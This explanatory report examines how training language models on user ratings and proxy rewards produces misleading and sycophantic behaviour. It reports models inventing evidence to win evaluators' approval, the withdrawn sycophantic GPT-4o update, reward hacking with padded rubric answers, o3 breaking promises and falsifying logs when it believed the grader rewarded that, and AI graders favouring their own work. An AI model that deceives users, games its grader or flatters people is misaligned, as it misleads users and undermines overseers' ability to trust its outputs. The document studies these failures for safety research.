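People can also reward wrong answers when they have all the information they need to judge them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct judgements.

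The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One was built from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
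|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

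The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

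Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the reading model received only the beginning of each passage, and in 86% to 88% of cases this didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The reading model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could only learn to sound more convincing.

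Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming task, where the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

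The critique is convincing about the reading task, where the original figures don't show what ordinary RLHF does to a model that has the relevant facts. The programming figures are uncertain until someone reruns the experiment. But the flawed reading experiment resembles some kinds of advice, because an assistant often can't know whether the nurse's clinic will survive, and an annotator can't check. Sounding convincing may again be the easiest way to earn a higher rating. The corrected experiment suggests that giving the model and its grader access to the facts removes much of that incentive.

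### Later models

The most direct follow-up to Williams and colleagues comes from Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the users susceptible. Models again targeted susceptible users, but the relation between targeting and model size depended on the setting. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated susceptible users than others. This gap was smaller for larger models in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84) but larger in action advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72). By changing one feature at a time, they traced the reversal to details such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist. So a developer can't assume that a bigger model will be safer or more dangerous under this kind of training.

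Eshuijs and colleagues also qualify two of the earlier findings. Most safety benchmarks still failed to predict which models would become harmful, but a good sycophancy score before training did predict less targeting in action advice. Their training method also preserved some of the protection from earlier safety training, because it compares five answers to the same user and so can reinforce only what the model already tends to say to that user. Williams and colleagues instead picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful answer a better chance of entering the training data.

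These models were old by 2026, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides related evidence from a more capable one. It compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one run of reinforcement learning. The researchers taught each version either that its grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's behaviour depended much more on this belief, and it broke the promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying logs, showed the same pattern. This dependence on the grader is a sign of learned manipulation, so such manipulation is a more realistic concern for recent models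 than it was in 2024. However, the tests didn't involve advice to users, and o3 learned these beliefs from the researchers, not from ratings.

### How gullible are the simulated users?

Critics can reasonably object that Williams and colleagues' simulated users were easier to please than real people. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a systematic positive bias that makes language models playing users accept recommendations unrealistically often, and Chen found that simulated customers resisted less than real ones. The settings were also artificial. Williams and colleagues concede that a real booking tool wouldn't always fail, and that harmful choices wouldn't reliably lead to the good experiences that raised ratings in the action-advice setting. Their simulation also scored every conversation, whereas real users rarely click a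 feedback button, so models would probably learn more slowly from real feedback.

Their main reply is that the argument holds even if only a few real users reward harmful answers, as the 2% result shows. This answers the claim that most people are too sensible to be fooled. It is a weaker answer to the claim that real susceptibility is hard to spot, although the experiments without background notes suggest that a conversation can reveal enough. Gullibility hardly matters for booking assistance, because even a sensible person would thank an assistant that reported a successful booking.

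In Liang and colleagues' study, real people also made worse purchases with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they were experienced, knew that answers might be wrong and had money at stake. That result is a valid measurement of how people responded, whatever the faults in how the model came to be misleading. Paid evaluators may be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the individual evaluator and can't adapt to their weaknesses.

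None of this shows how often the behaviour would arise in a real product. Williams and colleagues didn't train on real users because doing so would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a safer approach, with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It records manipulative cues in a model's messages and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. Such experiments can measure how susceptible people are to manipulation, but finding out whether training on their ratings would exploit that susceptibility requires data from assistants already trained on real feedback.

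## What user ratings reveal in deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

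### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company usually tests small changes to training one at a time, then combines the promising ones in a single model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

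Changes that are harmless separately can together cause flattering answers to score higher than honest ones. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher after any single change, but the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher after all three.

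The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good results with users.

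According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, the version that won the A/B tests did so because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's statement differs on this last point, maintaining that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that has learned to flatter users for clicks will also do well in a test that counts clicks. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which is probably why some noticed a problem.

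The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback had probably helped to cause the fault, but it also helped to expose it, perhaps because the full release reached far more people than the A/B test.

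The incident shows that a model can win users' approval and still fall far enough short of its developer's own standard of good behaviour to be withdrawn. It doesn't show that the thumbs reward caused the model's faults, because several changes shipped together and neither of OpenAI's statements compares the update with a version without the new reward. There were also warning signs before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times report, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Harm to users is a plausible inference from the incident, but OpenAI's statements contain no measurements of what happened to people who took the model's advice.

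OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight on hands-on testing, a trial phase for volunteers and fuller release notes. In its first statement, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction should help when users come to regret advice, but not when they never discover the mistake, as with the laptop buyer.

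### Changing only the weight on approval

Meta has run a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o incident lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, which users do for only about 0.1% of replies. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

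| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells came from the training data. People often close a conversation with a heart, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. An adviser that asks fewer questions could easily miss that the nurse has no savings to fall back on if the clinic closes.

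Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated positively with helpfulness, so hearts could have looked like a safe target. Because only the weight on predicted hearts changed, the experiment is good evidence that rewarding them caused these differences. But the helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences, so the experiment compares two proxies and doesn't measure impact. The gain was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies for the highest weight. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

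### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in users' conversations with Claude. They consider an interaction disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic, or their actions less consistent with their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning an interaction's potential to have one of these effects.

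They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic published a summary with these approximate rates:

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
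| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A conversation can have the potential to disempower a user without harming them. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has similar potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether harm follows depends on how the doctor acts. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

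They also looked for evidence in the conversations that the potential for disempowerment had become real, which they call actualised disempowerment. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values. They found no actualised cases involving value judgements in this sample. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

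### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

| Conversations | Share of positive ratings | Evidence the classifier required |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three types | Above the baseline | Features of the conversation |
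| User adopted a false belief | Above the baseline | A statement of conviction, an action based on the belief, or regret |
| User acted on a value judgement they didn't share | Below the baseline | Influence from the assistant and regret |
| User took an action that went against their values | Below the baseline | Influence from the assistant and regret, or recognition that the action wasn't their own choice |

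The ratings come from different conversations, and nobody rated the same advice twice, so they don't establish that people like such advice until they act on it. The low ratings are also partly a product of the definitions. The classifier relied on signs of regret, so someone who sent a message that Claude had written, felt happy with it and clicked thumbs-up wouldn't count as having taken a distorted action. The result therefore shows mainly that people who express regret also tend to give poor ratings.

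For false beliefs, the classifier accepted statements that showed no regret, such as a user thanking the assistant for opening their eyes. People who feel that way are likely to click thumbs-up, so the high ratings here also result partly from the classifier's criteria. They still illustrate a weakness of user feedback. In one group of about 50 such cases, users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions because of what they had come to believe, and most still believed it afterwards.

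Waiting longer for a rating wouldn't necessarily help, because people judge an outcome using the beliefs they hold at the time. If an assistant wrongly convinces someone that their partner is manipulating them, and that person leaves, a year later they may believe the advice saved them. Delayed ratings worked in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment because buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, but the person who left gets no equivalent information about their partner's motives.

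This limitation may affect many of the conversations in the study. Potential reality distortion most often concerned what another person thinks or feels, and later events often don't settle that question. A user who ends the relationship can also lose the best chance of finding out. The nurse is in a better position because she will know if the clinic closes.

### What a preference model rewards

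These ratings suggest a simple process in which users like disempowering replies, a preference model learns this from their feedback, and training then makes such replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested the second step with best-of-N sampling. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply from a model instructed to validate users and tell them what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, without those instructions, and another model judged which replies were disempowering.

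Researchers selected replies with a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they also used two artificial models, one that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and one that always avoided such replies. Selecting more strongly with the standard model did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies.

This counts against the simple story, but it isn't fully reassuring. The preference model didn't correct the behaviour either, and it was trained for honesty and harmlessness, so it differs from a reward based on raw clicks. The test also applied fairly little optimisation pressure. Choosing among 32 replies shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 2.5, according to the formula for best-of-N sampling, and a full training run could go further. The judge was also noisy, sometimes classifying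 replies differently for no apparent reason, or because one of two replies with the same advice added that the user knew best.

Some replies that the judge considered disempowering may have been good answers. In one example, an overwhelmed user with a report due hasn't eaten by the afternoon and asks the assistant to decide what they should do. One reply tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the directive reply 0.838 and the other −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a rater would have a 73% chance of preferring the directive reply, and that preference seems reasonable.

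Other evidence also suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the simple story implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as when the user was right. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the baseline.

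But an average can hide a strong preference in the cases that matter most. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built with annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who rates the replies, what they see and what their task is. A developer could therefore reduce the reward for bad agreement by changing how it collects comparisons, without giving up human feedback.

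### Other explanations for the high ratings

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and this alone could produce a difference in ratings. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with both personal and technical conversations. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate personal conversations, 82% of those ratings will be positive. If they are only one and a half times as likely to rate technical conversations, 78% of those ratings will be positive. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across subject areas, which makes this particular explanation less likely, but users within one area can also differ in how readily they rate conversations.

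Timing could also affect the comparison. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential also became more common, especially from about June 2025. If all the conversations with such potential had taken place between June and October 2025, about 83% of their ratings would have been positive even without any user preference for them, three points above the baseline for the whole period. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this effect.

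The rise in disempowerment potential has several possible explanations. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may have received fewer complaints about basic failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations.

User ratings don't show how the same user would have rated a different reply. Someone in distress may have given a thumbs-up because the assistant was patient, despite its bad advice. An equally patient but more honest reply might have earned the same rating, in which case training on ratings would put little pressure on the model to give bad advice. The rating also applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked.

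Classifier errors matter more for rare events. The main classifier came within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but it could still make many mistakes about severe cases. If it wrongly labelled 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, about two-thirds of the conversations with that label would be mislabelled. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

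If users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, they should have given worse ratings to conversations with more of it, but they didn't. This is a good reason not to rely on thumbs-up clicks to detect the problem. It is much weaker evidence that users prefer disempowering replies to good alternatives.

### What daily users say they gain

Many people who rely on chatbots believe that doing so gives them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded video diaries about their use of AI, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to take meaningful action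 to shape the world around them. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing better with other people. Some also felt better able to handle institutions. One father, for example, learned enough about autism to question his son's clinicians.

These gains often mattered more to participants than accuracy. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including escaping a religious cult. People can therefore keep using a chatbot that has given them a wrong answer because of benefits that a test of accuracy would miss.

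The study did not measure whether people's abilities or circumstances improved, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory. Recruiting daily users also excluded people who had tried a chatbot, found it unhelpful and stopped. Even among these daily users, many worried about becoming dependent or losing skills, and one woman described repeatedly revising work emails with ChatGPT, then blaming herself for the wasted time.

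Participants with the least stable lives tended to use chatbots for the most sensitive problems, and they reported the largest gains. In the Claude data, signs of vulnerability were associated with more disempowerment potential. The two findings could be about the same people. One participant, whom the researchers call Angela, had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends and family. She credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A classifier run on her conversations might have flagged the chatbot's verdicts on her partner and manager as value judgement distortion, while Angela would presumably have given them a thumbs-up. Whether the advice was good depends partly on how her partner and manager really behaved, which can't be determined from the transcript or her rating.

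## Checking the proxy against a stronger measure before release

Ratings from live users arrive only after people have received the advice. Developers can look for divergence earlier with a gold measure, such as ratings from a panel of doctors or a much stronger AI grader, which they trust more than the proxy but find too expensive to use throughout training. Developers increase the optimisation pressure step by step, either by sampling more answers in best-of-N or by training for longer, and record both scores at each step. As long as both rise, the proxy is still a useful target. If the gold score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, researchers call this overoptimisation.

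Comparing only the first and last models can miss a decline in the gold score during training. If an adviser's gold score rises from 50 to 55 over a training run, the run looks like a success, but the score may have reached 65 halfway through.

### The curves of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, set the pattern for this test. A fixed reward model stood in for human annotators. Its choices provided the training data for the proxy reward models, and its scores were the gold measure. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted a curve to the gold score for each method:

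best-of-N: gain in gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and b reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N sampling. The gain peaks where a − 2bd = 0, at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. By the best-of-N formula, this corresponds to roughly 1,400 samples.

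| Answers sampled (N) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

A hundred samples give 94% of the best possible gain, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

The formula can also be used to roughly forecast the peak from two readings. Dividing the gain by d gives a straight line, a − bd, so two points are enough to estimate a and b. In this example, the peak predicted from readings at 4 and 100 samples would be at 1,400. The forecast depends on the same curve continuing to hold, which it may not in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

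For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.4, d is about 4.5 at the peak. If b is 0.2, as in the best-of-N example, d would be about 55, a KL divergence of nearly 3,000. Developers therefore can't use a and b from a best-of-N experiment to decide when to stop training.

### How much pressure the data can support

A proxy based on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

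gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where:

- σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among possible answers;
- K is the KL divergence that the developer allows;
- M is the number of comparisons;
- p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

A KL divergence of K allows a policy to pick the best of roughly e^K answers, but it can select a good answer only if the comparisons contain information about that answer. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The smaller of e^K and 2pM sets the limit, so more optimisation or more data helps only if it raises the smaller number.

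When p is 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the possible gain by only 37%. The KL divergence worth allowing rises from about 7 to 13.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), then used it to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Both fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The √(log M) curve also fitted well when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

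But the gold model generated the labels in this experiment, so their errors were random and more data brought the proxy closer to the gold measure. More data wouldn't correct a preference that annotators share, such as one for reassuring answers. The upper limit also levels off as pressure rises, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall. A developer can use the limit to judge when further optimisation has stopped being worthwhile, but not how much harm that optimisation might do.

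### When an AI judge grades against a rubric

Newer training methods often replace the reward model with an AI judge and a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Developers use these methods for medical advice and other open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained versions of the open model Qwen3 this way, using medical and science rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the current model on a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers. They used the stronger judge only for these checks because it cost about 20 times as much.

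On the medical benchmark, which has criteria written by physicians, both scores rose at first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell by almost 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content. Every late science answer reached the length limit. On the final answers, the training judge often marked criteria as met when the stronger judge did not, but it rejected no more than about 3% of those the stronger judge accepted.

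Yang and colleagues' remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. They use the full rubric for evaluation. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model had these gold scores:

| Benchmark and training | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, half removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
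| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak. A developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a better model than one who removed criteria and kept training, especially in science. Periodic gold checks are therefore more useful than removing criteria, although removing criteria helps a developer who can't check often or doesn't know when to stop. Medical results were slightly worse with 60% of the criteria removed than with all of them, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

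### Legal answers that never arrive

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a deliberately poor proxy, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions, requiring each reply to end with a line giving the answer.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
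|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies that gave a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of usable ones | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

The fall in accuracy came from missing answers, which the limit on reply length may explain. Replies could contain at most 256 tokens, but the reward for length continued well beyond that. By the second half of training the average reply had 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off many answers before the last line. This is a simpler explanation than Sahoo and Shenk's interpretation that the model learned to sound like a lawyer without committing itself. They acknowledge that the limit could explain part or all of the collapse, and that testing the same model with a higher limit would settle the question. They ran the training only once, and the 65.7% is based on about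 35 answers, too few to show that the model's legal reasoning survived.

In both cases the proxy rose while users got less, but a developer's chance of noticing would have depended on the gold score. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, about 50 replies in 100 were right and 40 wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7 were right and 4 wrong, for an average of 0.03. The average fell by only 0.07, although the number of answers fell from about 90 to 11 in every 100 replies. Recording right, wrong and missing answers separately would have made this loss obvious.

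Accuracy also fell very early, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 on a smaller set of 84 questions. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, whereas in the best-of-N example the gold score was still rising at a divergence hundreds of times larger. No single KL limit is safe for every proxy, as the theory of correlated proxies would predict.

Another score, designed to detect replies that merely looked lawyerly, also failed. It mostly measured length, which the training reward also encouraged, so almost every reply scored near the top of the scale. A citation check failed too, because it required little more than a plausible format. All 12 case names that the software extracted after training passed. Only a search of a case database could have shown whether the cases existed.

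### Setting a goal against a preference

A gold measure can reveal divergence only if the test questions include cases where the answer that pleases users differs from the one that helps them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark of 250 scenarios written so that a user's immediate preference works against a long-term goal. In one, someone wants to get fit without injury but prefers extreme challenges to a gradual increase in training.

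The test used one model, Qwen3 235B, which advised a simulated user who argued for the preference over ten rounds. A second copy of the model played the user. After each reply, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the advice still served the long-term goal. The adviser could keep or reconsider its position, and it sided with the preference more often as the conversation went on. In the fitted statistical model, the odds of this rose by about 40% per round.

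The adviser's odds of siding with the preference were about 4.6 times as high when the simulated user drew on a description of their personality and circumstances to argue from personal experience as when the user raised generic objections. Giving the adviser the same description made no clear difference.

A test with only one reply could give a misleadingly good result. On a separate set of personal questions, Kelley and Riedl found that most of the nine models they tested challenged the user's view of a problem more often when given a description of the user. An evaluator who stopped there might conclude that personal information makes AI advisers more independent, and miss what happens when the user argues back.

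The benchmark has the usual weaknesses of simulated users and AI judges, and it treats the user's goal as fixed. Suppose the nurse wants to protect her income, but objects in the fourth round that the hospital's night shifts are making her ill. An adviser that then changes its recommendation may be responding sensibly to new information. Before using such scenarios to block a release, evaluators should have people check a sample of the changed answers to see which changed for a good reason and which changed only because the user persisted.

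### Does the model follow its grader or its users?

Some models could pass all these tests for the wrong reason. When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to help users and a model that aims to satisfy its grader behave alike. They may differ once the grader is absent or makes mistakes. The o3 experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* separates them by putting the two aims in conflict:

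1. Researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a grader rewarding one behaviour while users or the company's leaders want the opposite.
2. They generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

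The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. The two preferences must also conflict, because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style could reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

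The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(odds of the behaviour if the grader rewards it) − ln(odds if the grader rewards the opposite)

A positive gap means the model leans towards what it believes the grader rewards. The gap is a difference in log-odds, which makes it possible to compare behaviours that start at very different rates. In the promise-breaking test, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, compared with 9% in the opposite case, a gap of 4.2. The early version's gap was 0.7.

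To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The researchers also used the test on choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly favoured the grader during training, while its preferences among other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later model was simply more responsive to anything in the documents.

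The method isn't limited to code. To test an adviser, one copy of the model could be fine-tuned on documents saying that graders reward reassurance and users want frank advice, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy reassures the nurse about the clinic far more often than the second, the adviser is following its grader. But a small gap wouldn't prove that the adviser is sound, because fine-tuning doesn't always make the model use the new belief. On some tasks in the published study, the models rarely recalled it. The test also requires permission to fine-tune the model, so outside evaluators usually need the developer's help.

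### When the gold measure is wrong

A gold measure is still a proxy. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge received the same text as the training judge, and neither had information about what happened to a patient.

If the gold judge marks every answer five points too low, the whole curve moves down but peaks at the same step. Yang and colleagues use this argument to show that a fixed bias can't explain why their two curves diverged. The argument fails if the bias changes as the model does. Suppose the real quality of an adviser's answers falls from 60 to 55 while training brings its style closer to the gold judge's own, so that the judge's bonus for familiar phrasing grows from 2 points to 8. The recorded score rises from 62 to 63, hiding the decline. A judge that penalizes long lists could instead record a decline that isn't real. Yang and colleagues accept that their curves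 alone can't rule out a changing bias, so the headings and placeholder lists in the answers are important evidence.

AI graders tend to favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. In October 2026, the best two models averaged 65% by the standards the group applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The following month, none of the six models covered in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met the standard for an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a developer who had let them grade themselves would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether they were ready to replace that work.

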